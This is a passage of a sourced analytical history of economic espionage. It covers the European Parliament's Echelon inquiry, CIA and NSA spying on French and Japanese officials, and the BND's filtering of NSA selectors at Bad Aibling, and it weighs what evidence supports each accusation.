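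Such leaked papers are good evidence that American officials privately believed what they said in public, but they contain no direct proof of theft, such as a stolen blueprint. Some of the accusations also look weaker now than when they were made. In 1997 an FBI affidavit stated that David Tenenbaum, a US Army engineer in Michigan, had admitted giving classified information to Israeli liaison officers for ten years. He denied being a spy, and prosecutors never charged him. In 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general found that investigators had subjected him to unusual scrutiny because of his faith and background. An Israeli government spokesman, David Bar-Illan, had already complained to the Los Angeles Times (1997) about the coverage: "The appearance made big news; the disappearance did not."

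One American admitted to economic espionage for Israel's benefit, but he never reached an Israeli spy. Elliot Doxer worked in the finance department of Akamai, an internet company in Massachusetts. In 2006 he wrote to the Israeli consulate in Boston and offered his employer's secrets. An FBI agent posing as an Israeli intelligence officer eventually answered, and for about 18 months Doxer left him customer lists and contracts at a hiding place. Doxer pleaded guilty in 2011 under section 1831, which does not require the foreign government to take part, and received six months in prison. Prosecutors alleged no wrongdoing by Israel and thanked it for its cooperation, which suggests that the consulate had reported the offer. That is weak evidence of restraint, since a cautious service might report any stranger who writes in as a possible trap. But the case is not evidence of Israeli espionage,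 though it can look that way in a list of convictions.

### Different needs from France's

Israeli officers were often already inside American plants as customers, whereas French intelligence had to recruit someone inside the company. The Israelis wanted technology mostly for military use. Exports were also a motive, and American officials say some technology later went to China. But even the commercial motive was tied to defense, because arms exports help a small country pay for its own weapons.

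The embargoes also gave Israel a reason to steal that France mostly lacked. The French company Bull could try to license IBM's technology, and eventually did, but Israel could not buy a nuclear trigger or, after 1982, an American cluster bomb at any price. Refusing to sell a technology protects it only if the ally cannot get it another way, and Israel had many people in the factories that made what it wanted.

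In 1998, Clarke predicted that Israeli espionage would become more like French espionage. As Israel built up its software and biotechnology industries, he expected its intelligence services to go after bids, customer lists and marketing plans. He gave reasons but no examples, and he conceded that Israeli companies by then had much better access to foreign capital and joint ventures. Such access, like the option of selling to an American company, reduces a start-up's need for espionage.

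## Echelon and the European Parliament inquiry

Echelon, an American-led system for intercepting satellite communications, did not require people who worked for or visited the target companies, as French and Israeli intelligence mostly did. In the late 1990s it became the subject of the most famous accusation of economic espionage against the United States and Britain, and the European Parliament spent a year investigating it. Schmid (2001), the member who drafted the findings, concluded in *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception* that the system existed but that nobody had substantiated a case of its use to help a company.

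### Satellites and keywords

To send a call across an ocean by satellite, a telephone operator beamed it up from a ground station. The satellite, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, sent it back down in a beam that could cover much of a continent. Anyone there with a suitable dish could record all the traffic in the beam, including messages meant for other countries. The Five Eyes had stations in several parts of the world, so they could listen to satellites over different oceans and sometimes pick up both halves of a conversation.

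Computers then searched the traffic for keywords, which worked for faxes and emails. They could also identify a known speaker's voice, but in 2001 they could not reliably recognise words spoken by unfamiliar speakers, so most phone calls were much harder to search. Analysts, who were always few, read what was left.

The popular belief that Echelon intercepted everything came partly from a study by Steve Wright for STOA, the Parliament's technology assessment office. Wright claimed that the National Security Agency (NSA) routinely intercepted all emails, phone calls and faxes in Europe. Schmid found this technically impossible. Satellites carried at most 5 percent of international communications in Central Europe, because a single optical fibre could carry 128 times as many calls as a satellite channel. The Five Eyes could tap Europe's cables at reasonable cost only where they came ashore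 in Britain.

Schmid's best numbers come from Germany's foreign intelligence service. About 10 million international communications entered or left Germany every day in 2000. Some 800,000 of them went by satellite, and the service ran about 75,000 through its search engine, less than 1 percent of the total. Schmid thought this showed roughly what other services could do, but the comparison is weak because the NSA was much larger.

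He was also too confident about the internet. He wrote that only a small proportion of European traffic still passed through the United States, but a footnote describes a test in which messages from Luxembourg to neighbouring Belgium took that route, and messages from Germany to France went through Britain. A few test routes do not measure total traffic, but they suggest that the Five Eyes could reach more of it than he thought.

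### Campbell's report and the committee

In 1999 STOA published a second study, by the British journalist Duncan Campbell. According to *The ECHELON Affair* (Piodi and Mombelli, 2014), a history from the Parliament's archives, Campbell estimated that the Five Eyes ran 120 satellite collection systems, 40 of them aimed at Western commercial satellites. He also described cases in which European companies had allegedly lost contracts because of American interception. He later told the Parliament that the system concentrated on set priorities and on requests from its government "clients", and he did not believe that it caught everything.

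When Campbell presented his study in February 2000, it lacked enough detail about companies that had suffered from Echelon, so Graham Watson, the chairman of the civil liberties committee, invited them to come forward. The Greens then collected 170 signatures for a formal committee of inquiry. On 5 July 2000 the Parliament instead set up a temporary committee, which had weaker rights to see documents.

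Schmid gave legal reasons for not setting up a committee of inquiry. Such a committee could examine only breaches of Community law, which did not cover national security, and governments could refuse to cooperate by citing secrecy. Piodi and Mombelli suspect that the large political groups also wanted to avoid accusing Britain. Both explanations are plausible. The temporary committee that Parliament set up instead could not force anyone from an intelligence service to answer questions.

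Most of the useful witnesses were journalists, researchers and politicians. Campbell stressed the damage to European business, but James Bamford, an American author of books on the NSA, said he had no proof that the agency passed information to American firms. Arthur Paecht, who had investigated Echelon for the French National Assembly, agreed that there was no proof but thought Europe should protect itself anyway because the spying was technically possible. António Vitorino, the European commissioner for justice, joked that he believed in God and in Echelon but had met neither, and other commissioners also had little to add.

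In May 2001 a delegation went to Washington, where the State Department, the CIA and the NSA cancelled their meetings at the last minute. So did the Advocacy Center, a Commerce Department unit that helps American companies win foreign contracts. The center's refusal was the most damaging, because Campbell had suggested that it was the link between the spies and the companies. The delegation did meet members of the House intelligence committee and James Woolsey, who repeated, without giving examples, his public defence of spying on firms that pay bribes.

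### Existence and economic use

The committee adopted Schmid's report on 3 July 2001. Its main conclusion was that the existence of a global interception system run by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand was "no longer in doubt". The system was probably called Echelon, though the committee considered the name a minor detail. The system was meant to intercept private and commercial communications rather than military ones, but its capabilities were "probably not nearly as extensive" as some media had assumed.

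No member government had confirmed all of this. Schmid inferred it from the location and size of antennas, declassified American documents, statements by former employees and other clues. This parliamentary finding is strong because several independent kinds of evidence supported it.

Contemporary summaries disagree about what Schmid concluded on economic espionage. Agence Europe headlined its summary *No proof of economic espionage* (2001), while Statewatch's *European Parliament adopts Echelon Spy System report* (2001) reports that he told the Parliament the system was also used for economic espionage. The report itself supports Agence Europe's headline. It calls spying to give domestic firms a competitive advantage "intolerable" and notes that people frequently accuse the system of this, "although no such case has been substantiated".

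The report accepted that American agencies intercepted detailed communications between companies, particularly when a contract was at stake, and that they justified this as a way to fight bribery. It saw a risk that the information could also be used to help competitors, but the committee did not establish that this had happened.

This does not clear the agencies. Schmid himself pointed out that interception leaves no evidence a company could use in court. According to Statewatch, the Christian Democrat Christian von Boetticher said in the plenary debate that victims had talked to the committee but were not prepared to go to court. If so, the committee heard more than it could publish, but outsiders cannot judge how good that testimony was.

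The Aspin–Brown Commission found that about 95 percent of economic intelligence came from open sources. Schmid reports this correctly in one chapter of the report, but the resolution misstates it, citing "authoritative sources" in Washington for the claim that 5 percent of secretly gathered intelligence is used as economic intelligence. The resolution also cites the same unnamed sources' estimate that such surveillance could earn American industry up to $7 billion in contracts, but it does not explain how they arrived at that figure.

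### The table of cases

Schmid collected the published accusations in a long table. This is a shorter version:

| Target and date | Alleged spy | What the spy was after | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France passengers, until 1994 | French intelligence | Conversations in first class | Bugs found; the airline apologised |
| Airbus, 1994 | NSA | Faxes and calls about a Saudi order | American firms won |
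| BASF, undated | A marketing manager | A process for making a skin-cream ingredient | Attempt discovered |
| German economics ministry, 1997 | CIA | High-tech products, exports to Iran | Agent withdrawn |
| Dasa (arms), 1996–99 | Russian intelligence | Missile documents | A court found the damage minor |
| Enercon (wind power), about 1994 | Kenetech, an engineer or the NSA | Turbine design | An American patent for a rival |
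| Exporters to East Germany (1970s) and Libya (about 1990) | German intelligence | Banned exports | Deliveries continued |
| Japanese carmakers, 1995 | US government | Emissions standards | Not stated |
| Japanese trade ministry, 1996 | CIA | Position in talks on car imports | The US negotiator accepted the lowest offer |
| Los Alamos laboratory, 1988 | Israel | Nuclear weapon fuses | The hackers fled to Israel |
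| General Motors and Volkswagen, 1992–93 | The manager José Ignacio López, or the NSA | GM's plans; a VW videoconference | Settlement between the companies |
| Siemens, 1993 | French intelligence or unknown | Costs of a Korean railway bid | The French-built train won |
| Thomson-CSF, 1994 | NSA, CIA | Talks on a Brazilian radar contract | Raytheon won |
| Thyssen, 1990 | BP | Faxes about a North Sea contract | BP sued Thyssen |
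| Volkswagen, 1996 | Unknown | New models, by hidden camera | Not stated |

Most of these cases are unrelated to Echelon. Several involve hidden cameras, employees or hackers, and in some the alleged spy was a company. The sources are mainly German newspapers, magazines and books, and one German article from 1998 is a source for six of the cases. That article is the only source for the claim that Air France publicly apologised for microphones in first class. The table gives no flight or exact date for this claim, so the entry is weak evidence for the old rumour.

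Echelon appears by name in only one of the table's cases, that of Enercon. According to an unidentified NSA employee, the system supplied Kenetech, an American rival, with details of Enercon's turbine. But according to the same entry, an engineer also passed on details and a Kenetech employee photographed the plant, which would have been enough without satellite interception. Schmid used Enercon as an example of how differently the press could report a single case.

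The López affair, if the story is true, was an odd kind of economic espionage. López had left General Motors for Volkswagen and was accused of taking secret documents with him. The NSA allegedly recorded a videoconference between him and Volkswagen's head, Ferdinand Piëch, and sent the recording to General Motors. General Motors would then have received evidence that its own documents had been stolen, although the recording might well have contained other things of interest.

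### Airbus in Saudi Arabia

In 1994 American manufacturers beat Airbus to an order from the Saudi national airline worth about $6 billion. Campbell, relying on articles in the Baltimore Sun and the Washington Post, wrote that the NSA had intercepted faxes and phone calls between Airbus and the Saudis and had discovered bribes. In November 2000 the German magazine Wirtschaftswoche also claimed that the NSA had forwarded the information to Boeing and McDonnell Douglas.

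The outcome of the contest is well established. The interception is plausible because Woolsey has admitted that the United States spied on European companies to detect bribery. Negotiators abroad who consult their head office are also among the few people who regularly send sensitive commercial information over long distances. But Woolsey did not confirm this case, and the table cites no court or inquiry that established the bribes. The magazine is the only source for the claim that Boeing and McDonnell Douglas received the intercepts. Saudi Arabia also depended on American military protection, which was a good reason to buy American aircraft regardless of what Airbus offered.

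### Thomson-CSF in Brazil

The other well-known case concerns a surveillance system for the Amazon, worth $1.4 billion. The French electronics company Thomson-CSF lost the contract to Raytheon, an American one. Schmid's table contains three versions of how this happened:

- In a book by the journalist Andreas Förster, American agencies intercepted the French bidder's communications and found bribery. President Clinton complained to Brazil, which then gave Raytheon the contract.
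- In Wirtschaftswoche, the US Commerce Department "made efforts" on Raytheon's behalf. The entry does not mention interception.
- In Campbell's study, the NSA discovered that members of the Brazilian selection panel had taken bribes, and the findings went to Raytheon.

Campbell cited Raytheon's announcement of the contract and a New York Times article about how Washington helps American exporters. He added that Raytheon supplied equipment to Sugar Grove, an American interception station. This shows that the company had a business relationship with the NSA, but not that the agency gave it anything about Thomson. The US government quite likely lobbied for Raytheon, as governments openly do for exporters. The interception and the handover are both allegations from the press.

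If the bribery accounts are right, both cases may have followed the procedure that Woolsey described, in which American officials confront the foreign government and tell the American bidder nothing. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, nearly confirmed this procedure in April 2000, when he told a House committee that the agency passed evidence of bribery to other parts of the government, which looked for ways to help an American company. He also admitted that no law prohibited collecting secrets for companies, but said that the agencies did not do it. It could therefore be true both that nobody had substantiated a handover, as Schmid said, and that Airbus and Thomson lost their contracts because of American spying, as Campbell said.

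Schmid rejected bribery as a justification for spying. An international convention in force since 1999 required its members to make bribing foreign officials a crime, so he saw no gap in the law that would justify spying. He also cited a ranking of 19 exporting countries by their companies' willingness to pay bribes, compiled by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, in which Germany and the United States shared ninth place. France, Spain and Italy did worse, so the American complaint had some basis. Even with the convention in force, investigators still have to find out about a bribe before they can act on it.

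### Loyalty and privacy

Under the EU treaties, the legality of an interception system depended on its purpose. Schmid argued that spying for state security lay outside the EC Treaty, but that collecting secrets for companies fell within it, because the treaty required member states to be loyal to their common aims, which included a market based on free competition. A member state that took part in a system used this way would break European law. In practice this applied to Britain, and perhaps to Germany, which hosted an American listening station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria. The United States was not bound by the treaty.

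Erkki Liikanen, speaking for the European Commission (2001), broadly accepted this distinction. He added that passing intercepted data to companies could also violate the EU's data protection directives.

Schmid also made a broader argument based on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with them only under a law that people can read and whose effects they can foresee, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Schmid concluded that permanent, random interception would fail this test. The United States had not signed the convention, but a European state could not escape its own obligations by letting a foreign service intercept communications from its territory.

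The resolution gives national security as the only permitted ground for interference with privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights also lists the "economic well-being of the country", which a government could cite to defend economic intelligence, though it would struggle to justify sharing the results with a particular company.

### Letters without envelopes

Schmid thought companies should mainly protect themselves. He compared an unencrypted email to a letter without an envelope and noted that good encryption was affordable, and sometimes free for private users. He recommended open-source programs, whose code anyone can inspect for hidden access, and wanted the EU institutions to routinely encrypt their email.

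Only about half of the European Commission's external offices had encryption equipment, and it was an outdated model. In February 2001 Desmond Perkins, who ran the Commission's encryption unit, told the committee that the NSA usually checked the Commission's systems, and mentioned that he had relatives there. The Commission called this a misunderstanding, and one of his superiors denied any contact with the NSA.

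Encryption would have helped Airbus or Thomson if someone was really reading their faxes, but it would not have protected Enercon from a man with a camera. Schmid himself thought most industrial espionage took place inside or near the company, through employees, stolen laptops and computer intrusion. Encrypting messages, his best advice on Echelon, therefore did not address the larger problem.

### Dissent and the vote

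The committee approved the report by 27 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. The critics wrote four minority opinions:

- Giuseppe Di Lello, Pernille Frahm and Alain Krivine, from the left, wanted Britain to leave Echelon and Germany to close the station on its soil.
- The Greens Patricia McKenna and Ilka Schröder called it hypocritical to condemn Echelon while planning a European secret service. They wanted to abolish secret services altogether.
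- Jean-Charles Marchiani, a French nationalist, complained that Britain had put its English-speaking partners before Europe and would face no sanctions.
- Maurizio Turco, an Italian Radical, wrote that Germany and the Netherlands certainly had similar technology and France probably did. Better encryption, he thought, would only lead to better code-breaking.

Turco's point about other countries was sound. Schmid's own overview of the intelligence services lists France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and several other EU members as intercepting civilian communications. He also considered France the only member state able to run a global system alone. The Parliament was judging a practice that many EU governments also engaged in, on a smaller scale.

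On 5 September 2001 the full Parliament adopted the resolution by 367 votes to 159, with 34 abstentions, according to Piodi and Mombelli and Agence Europe's *Parliament calls for a European surveillance system to be set up* (2001). *Echelon interception system* (2001), in the European Parliament's online database, gives 154 votes against. The figure of 159 is more likely, since it appears in both the news reports of the time and the later history. Most Socialists and Christian Democrats voted in favour, as did the Liberals. The left, most Greens and the British Conservatives were among the opponents, probably for different reasons.

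The resolution asked member states to promise not to spy on one another's industries and called for talks with Washington on economic intelligence. It left out Schmid's recommendation that Britain explain its role in Echelon and the system's use for industrial espionage.

### After 11 September

Six days after the vote, the attacks on New York and Washington made governments want more interception. In October 2002 the Council and the Commission reported to the Parliament on their response to the resolution. They mostly discussed data protection and network security, and Carlos Coelho, who had chaired the committee, regretted that the report seemed to have been forgotten. In a second resolution on 7 November, the Parliament complained about the response and asked the intelligence services to cooperate more closely against terrorism. This request was consistent with the 2001 resolution, which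 had already called for member states to pool their interception resources.

Later disclosures confirmed the first part of Schmid's conclusions. In 2010 the British and American governments published early versions of the agreement behind the Five Eyes. In 2015 Campbell published an internal NSA newsletter, leaked by Edward Snowden, which described Echelon as a programme for collecting traffic from Intelsat, the main international satellite network. The name was therefore real, but it referred to something narrower than the system the public had imagined, which intercepted all communications worldwide.

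Schmid's reassurance about cables no longer held by the early 2010s. Snowden's documents show that the British signals agency was by then tapping optical fibres on a very large scale, at the landing points Schmid had identified as the weak spot. The internet had grown enormously since 2001, so this does not prove that he was wrong then. None of these disclosures showed what had happened to Airbus's faxes, although documents leaked from 2013 on reveal a good deal about American economic intelligence on allies.

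## American economic intelligence on allied governments and companies

American officials rarely deny collecting economic intelligence on allies, but they do deny that it reaches American companies. Associated Press' *WikiLeaks says NSA spied on French business* (2015) reports that they reserve the term "economic espionage" for theft that benefits American firms, so the dispute is about what officials do with intercepted messages after reading them. Testing the denial means checking, for each operation or document, whether a company was the target, who received the results, and whether there is evidence that an American competitor got them.

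### The prime minister's adviser

In 1992 Henri Plagnol, who taught at the Sciences Po university in Paris, began having lunch with an American called Mary Ann Baumgartner. She said she ran the Dallas Market Center, a foundation for clearing up misunderstandings between Europe and the United States, but she worked for the CIA. The following year Plagnol became an adviser to the new prime minister, Édouard Balladur. According to a French history of the DST, France's counterintelligence service, he gave her classified information, including the country's baseline positions in the GATT world trade talks.

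According to a Taipei Times (2003) summary of the newly released book, Raymond Nart of the DST told Plagnol who his lunch companion was, and Plagnol had to resign. A month later, Nart asked him to keep meeting her and feed her false information. He did so until December 1993, when the trade talks ended and the DST told the CIA that it had been caught.

Accounts of what the CIA paid Plagnol range from about $100 a meeting (Inter Press Service) to $1,000 in cash (Drozdiak, 1995, *Resentment Over U.S.-French Spy Flap Could Last Years*). They also disagree about what the CIA got in return. Plagnol, who had an obvious reason to play the material down, maintained that any attentive reader of French newspapers could have found all of it. That is hard to reconcile with the classified negotiating positions in the book. But once the DST was choosing what he passed on, much of it was presumably harmless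 or wrong.

Besides the approach to Plagnol, two other CIA agents reportedly asked officials at the communications ministry about the trade talks. *French expel Americans for spying* (Dejevsky, 1995) describes a DST report that also listed as targets technology in the space, arms and aeronautical industries, and developments in physics, chemistry and biotechnology.

The best-supported target is France's position on television and telecommunications. France wanted to restrict imports of American programmes, and the Los Angeles Times article *Downplayed by CIA, Paris Incident Has Wide Impact* (1995) concluded that the CIA was, in effect, "spying for Hollywood". Only the American government could use France's negotiating position directly, but the film studios would have profited from a better deal without seeing the intelligence. The talks closed without an agreement on audiovisual trade, so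 the studios gained nothing. The DST's list of technologies would do more damage to the American claim, since an aircraft design is mainly useful to a manufacturer. But the list is the victim's account of what the Americans wanted, and none of these reports describes a technology they obtained.

A column in the Christian Science Monitor, *Why the French Expelled Those Five Americans*, claimed instead that France had set up sting operations to find out how the CIA had caused it to lose the Saudi and Brazilian contracts of 1994, and had caught Americans paying for information about French selling practices. This explanation doesn't fit Plagnol's case, because the DST had stopped using him by the end of 1993. Anger over the contracts may still help to explain why France exposed the affair in 1995, when it asked five Americans to leave.

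The evidence for the operation itself is good. Plagnol described his part under his own name, and an unnamed American official told Reuters that the French story was "substantially true". The Clinton Library, part of the US government's archives, still refers to "alleged" CIA economic espionage.

### Customers in Washington

John Deutch, who became director of the CIA in 1995, named the Treasury, the US Trade Representative's office and the National Economic Council among his agency's most important customers. *Clinton Reportedly Orders CIA to Focus on Trade Espionage* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) reports that the agency gave the American side Japan's bargaining positions during that spring's talks on cars. "We've done really well with the Japanese," an unnamed source told the newspaper.

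Firmer evidence comes from a 1979 United Nations trade conference in Manila. A declassified American report praises the intelligence support for "uncovering the West German fallback position" on financing a proposed fund. Duncan Campbell quotes it in *COMINT Impact on International Trade* (2001), a paper for the European Parliament's Echelon committee that the German magazine Telepolis published. The report is an official record of American spying on an ally's negotiators, and it supports the claim that the intelligence went to officials.

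Contracts are harder to fit into this account. Randall Fort, a former State Department intelligence official, said that under the first President Bush the NSA was monitoring communications about a $500 million power plant in Syria for other reasons when it found that the Japanese were paying bribes. Washington warned the Syrians, and an American company won the contract. Fort said that such finds had been accidental, but that afterwards officials would require the agencies to look for them.

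American intelligence agencies looked for more than bribery. In 1992 Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agencies needed to follow subsidies, unwritten agreements and lobbying by foreign governments. Two years later, in a discussion of such lobbying, a report to the congressional intelligence committees counted 72 occasions in 17 months on which policymakers had learned that American firms were at a disadvantage, in competitions worth $30 billion. In 1995 the Los Angeles Times reported that bribes had affected contracts worth the same amount. If the two figures have the same origin, someone had misdescribed lobbying, which the US government also does, as bribery.

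### The office in the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department is the most likely place for information to pass from spies to companies, because it receives intelligence and helps exporters. In 1977 it set up an Office of Intelligence Liaison, later renamed the Office of Executive Support. CIA officials staffed the office, which was allowed to hold intercepted communications.

Campbell quotes declassified minutes of meetings in the summer of 1994, when the US government was planning how to win business in Indonesia. Five of the 16 people at one meeting came from the CIA. One of them, Bob Beamer, suggested that the group add any "primary competitors" it knew of to its table of projects. This seems inconsistent with the claim that the CIA was interested only in foul play. But Beamer also wanted the table marked "For Official Use Only", a label for unclassified papers, so the competitors'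 names were probably not secret.

Loch Johnson gave the Baltimore Sun a more direct account. He had worked for the Aspin–Brown Commission, which cleared the agencies of being "tasked" to spy for companies. He said that someone at Commerce might call an executive and suggest that he would have a better chance "if you sweetened your bid a little", without mentioning the intelligence behind the advice. According to Johnson, Commerce had no written rules on what it could tell a company.

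Deutch came close to confirming this. When Senator Specter asked him how policymakers notified American companies of corrupt practices abroad, he replied, "I think that they are fairly aggressive in that," and offered to send a fuller answer. Woolsey, his predecessor, later said the companies were told nothing. Deutch may have been guessing, since he was describing other departments' practices, but his answer is hard to reconcile with a strict rule against telling companies.

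Companies did receive some intelligence. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA in the late 1970s, recalled that the agency once briefed a "couple of dozen" American firms on China's plans for hydroelectric plants. China was not an ally, and telling all the firms avoids favouring one bidder, but the briefing shows that "never" is too strong for American practice as a whole. For secrets taken from allies, the evidence is Johnson's general description, a claim by a named insider. Nobody has identified a case in which the secret, the official who passed it on and the company that used it are all known.

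### The $200 million requirement

On 23 June 2015 WikiLeaks began to publish *Espionnage Élysée*, a collection of NSA papers on France. It includes a list of 15 entries with French telephone numbers, all belonging to government offices or officials, among them the president's mobile phone and numbers for the junior minister for trade and the finance ministry. Each entry has a code for an "information need", a broad standing order that analysts write to serve policymakers and that rarely expires.

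The information need "France: Economic Developments" dates from 2002. On this list it applies to only one number, the agriculture ministry's switchboard. Six days later WikiLeaks released the text of the order, which covers much more than farming.

Arfi, Bredoux and colleagues, in *Revealed*, quote its section on foreign contracts. The NSA wanted reports on "impending French contract proposals or feasibility studies and negotiations" for large international sales or investments. A project qualified if it was of significant interest to the host country or was worth at least $200 million, so a smaller deal could also count. Financing information was wanted too. The sectors included:

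- information technology and telecommunications
- electric power, gas and oil, including nuclear and renewable energy
- transport, with high-speed rail mentioned by name
- environmental technology
- health care and biotechnology

The quoted passage does not limit the order to contracts in which someone suspects a bribe, and the same order has a separate heading for "questionable trade activities". This is the hardest part of the documents to reconcile with Woolsey's statement in 2000 that the United States spied on European firms because they bribed. The need to watch many contracts to find the corrupt ones could explain the order's breadth, but not its interest in feasibility studies, which engineers write long before there is a contract to award.

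Newspapers and WikiLeaks then read more into the order than it contains. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, said it required the interception of every French contract or negotiation above the threshold. The Associated Press went further, reporting that the NSA had eavesdropped on all such bids. An order to report on bids does not show how much the agency managed to collect. Fanstan and Assange (2015), in *NSA*, cited the French cybersecurity agency's estimate that about a hundred companies fitted the American criteria. A report carried by SecurityWeek similarly turned this estimate into a claim that the NSA had spied on some 100 companies.

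The intended readers were all government bodies. *WikiLeaks Publishes NSA Documents Detailing Economic Espionage by 'Five Eyes' Alliance* (Gosztola, 2015) lists the CIA, the Federal Reserve, the US Trade Representative, and the departments of Commerce, the Treasury, State and Homeland Security. Fanstan and Assange add Energy, Defense and the American military command in Europe. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve could obviously use news about the French economy. It is less clear why Commerce would need a French company's feasibility study, unless to help a competitor or to judge whether the French were competing fairly.

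Some of the material could also be shared with the other Five Eyes governments. VICE News noted that the Canadian company Bombardier had won large contracts for high-speed trains in France. The later American bans mention only American companies, and Baker notes that British law treats Britain's economic well-being as a legitimate purpose for intelligence. A partner government might therefore have been freer to use a report than the agency that produced it, though there is no sign that any partner gave material to a company.

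### What the NSA heard

The order describes the information the NSA wanted, but the reports published with it, which show some of what the agency collected, do not include any French company's bid.

In the earliest intercept, from 2004, Jean-David Levitte, the French ambassador in Washington, complains about a report on corruption in the UN's oil-for-food programme in Iraq. The report named no American companies, and he planned to give Congress and the press a list of those that had profited. The companies on his list would have wanted a warning, but there is no evidence that they received one. Gosztola dates the intercept to about 2008, but Arfi and colleagues' date of 2004 fits the timing of the controversy better.

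Two reports are about trade policy. In one, the French treasury official Renaud Lassus worries about President Sarkozy's remarks on the world trade talks. In the other, a French diplomat and the head of an EU trade section criticise American trade policy, including the planned Trans-Pacific Partnership.

Both intercepts of finance ministers date from 2012. In one, a treasury official briefed François Baroin on banking reform before meetings of the G7 and G20. In the other, Baroin's successor, Pierre Moscovici, told a senator, Martial Bourquin, that the economy was "worse than anyone can imagine" and that the government had to find at least another 33 billion euros. Moscovici's remarks might have been valuable to a bond trader, but they were also the kind of information the US Treasury would ordinarily want during the euro crisis.

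A March 2010 report in the first batch comes closest to covering a company's business. In it, two French diplomats discuss what Sarkozy will raise with President Obama, including a bid by the European aerospace group EADS to sell tanker aircraft to the US military, a contract Boeing also wanted. The ambassador says only that the deal is moving forward. The American government had its own reason to be interested, because it was the customer. The diplomats also mention a labelling dispute involving the drinks company Pernod Ricard, whose chairman had asked Sarkozy to intervene.

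The NSA described the source of most of these reports as "unconventional". *Wikileaks published some of the most secret NSA reports so far* (2015), a post on the specialist blog Electrospaces, suggests that this meant hacking or equipment in the American embassy, because a call between two Paris offices would not normally pass through an international cable. The post also argues that someone other than Edward Snowden leaked the documents. The Associated Press could not immediately verify them, but their markings and serial numbers match the NSA's known formats.

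Arfi and colleagues concede that nobody can tie a lost French contract to the eavesdropping, because the documents name no company as a target. They then revisit the troubles of Alcatel, Alstom and the chip-card maker Gemplus. A Texan investment fund bought 26 percent of Gemplus, but buying shares is legal, and the three companies' troubles add nothing to the evidence about the NSA.

### Gas and oil traders in Japan

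A month later, WikiLeaks' *Target Tokyo* (2015) listed 35 Japanese telephone targets, including Mitsubishi's natural gas division and Mitsui's petroleum division. The list also includes the cabinet office, the finance ministry, the trade minister and central bank officials. DW's *WikiLeaks* (2015) rightly calls them "potential" targets, since a number on a list does not prove that anyone recorded a call.

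Mitsubishi and Mitsui sell many goods, but the NSA was apparently interested in the divisions that deal in fuel. Japan imports nearly all its oil and gas, so Washington could learn from these divisions' calls about prices, shortages or purchases from countries under sanctions. The calls could also help an American energy company in a negotiation. The published reports do not show which purpose the NSA had, because they are based on intercepts from Japanese ministries and concern farm imports, trade talks, and energy and climate policy.

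| Document | Was a firm the target? | Who received it? | Delivery to a US competitor shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French telephone list | No | NSA analysts | No |
| Order on French contracts, 2002–2012 | Yes, but none by name | US departments, including Commerce; Five Eyes for some parts | No |
| Levitte on oil-for-food, 2004 | No, though he discussed firms | US officials; Five Eyes | No |
| French and EU officials on trade | No | US officials | No |
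| Sarkozy's agenda, 2010 | No, though it mentions EADS and Pernod Ricard | US officials only | No |
| Baroin and Moscovici, 2012 | No | US officials | No |
| Japanese telephone list | Yes, Mitsubishi and Mitsui | Not stated | No |
| Reports on Japanese policy | No | US officials; Five Eyes for one report | No |

The lack of any recorded delivery in these NSA papers supports the American claim less than it seems to. If Johnson is right, the tip would come later, in a telephone call from someone at the Commerce Department who did not mention the NSA, so the agency's files would probably not include it.

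### Advantage by another route

Critics think it matters little whether intelligence agencies pass what they collect to companies. Techdirt's *NSA — Despite Claiming It Doesn't Engage In Economic Espionage* calls the difference between spying on trade officials and spying on companies "a distinction without much meaning". Crikey, an Australian news site, cites Australia's bugging of East Timor's cabinet in 2004, when the two governments were negotiating a maritime boundary. The companies that hoped to extract the oil and gas stood to benefit directly from the result. Campbell also argues that Europe could suffer losses even if no American company ever saw an intercept.

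Campbell estimated those losses at between $13 billion and $145 billion. The lower figure covers contracts in which someone has alleged that intelligence played a role. The upper figure is the US government's own total for business saved from foreign bribery, and he admits that the published success stories do not show whether intelligence was involved.

American officials answer that economic spying should be judged by who receives the intelligence. The CIA's inspector general, Frederick Hitz, called industrial espionage "an unnecessary perversion of the intelligence process", and in 1995 CIA officials were asking not to be involved in spying on individual foreign businesses at an American company's request. The officials' argument is a good defence of spying on trade talks, because the government is a party to them and a lower tariff helps a whole industry, often including foreign firms.

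It is a poor defence of the order on French contracts, because a government can give a company an advantage in bidding without showing it the intelligence. In Brazil, officials reportedly used a rival's financing terms to improve the American offer. The 2014 ban, which came after these papers, would rule out such help if read literally, even if the company never learned where it came from. Officials seem to read the ban more narrowly.

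Records could show whether companies also received the information itself. An investigator studying a contract that an American firm won against an allied one would need the list of officials who read the intercepts, records of their calls and meetings with the American bidder, and the successive versions of its offer. If the bidder cut its price two days after a report reached Commerce, and its files contained no other explanation, that would be strong evidence of a tip. An executive's sworn account of the call would be stronger. If an inspector general compared these records for a few dozen contracts and found no such pattern, the American claim would have its first independent support. Some of the paperwork evidently exists, since the 1994 minutes were released under the Freedom of Information Act after a Commerce official who attended the meetings was accused of hiding financial links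 to an Indonesian company.

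## German and Danish services that spied on their European neighbours

The NSA also collected intelligence in Europe by sending partner services search terms, such as phone numbers and email addresses. In Germany and Denmark, these reportedly targeted neighbouring governments and European arms makers. Both arrangements had rules to protect the host country's own citizens, but the German record shows in unusual detail that such rules did little to protect anyone else.

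### How a selector reached the antennas

In 2004 the United States handed its satellite listening station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria to the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. In return, the BND shared with the NSA what it collected there. An April 2002 agreement protected Germans and Americans from the joint project and allowed European targets only on a few subjects.

The fullest account of how this worked comes from Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge, whose report to the Bundestag (2015) describes the route of an NSA selector:

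1. BND staff at Bad Aibling regularly fetched new selectors from the NSA and loaded them into a database, where each had the status "pending".
2. Once a week the BND ran the new arrivals through a filtering program called DAFIS. Until June 2008, staff had checked them by hand.
3. Selectors that passed went into the collection system, which searched satellite traffic for them. The others stayed in the database, marked "disapproved".
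4. When a selector produced a match, DAFIS also checked the intercepted message, in case the person at the other end was protected.
5. The remaining messages went to the NSA automatically, and the BND kept a copy.

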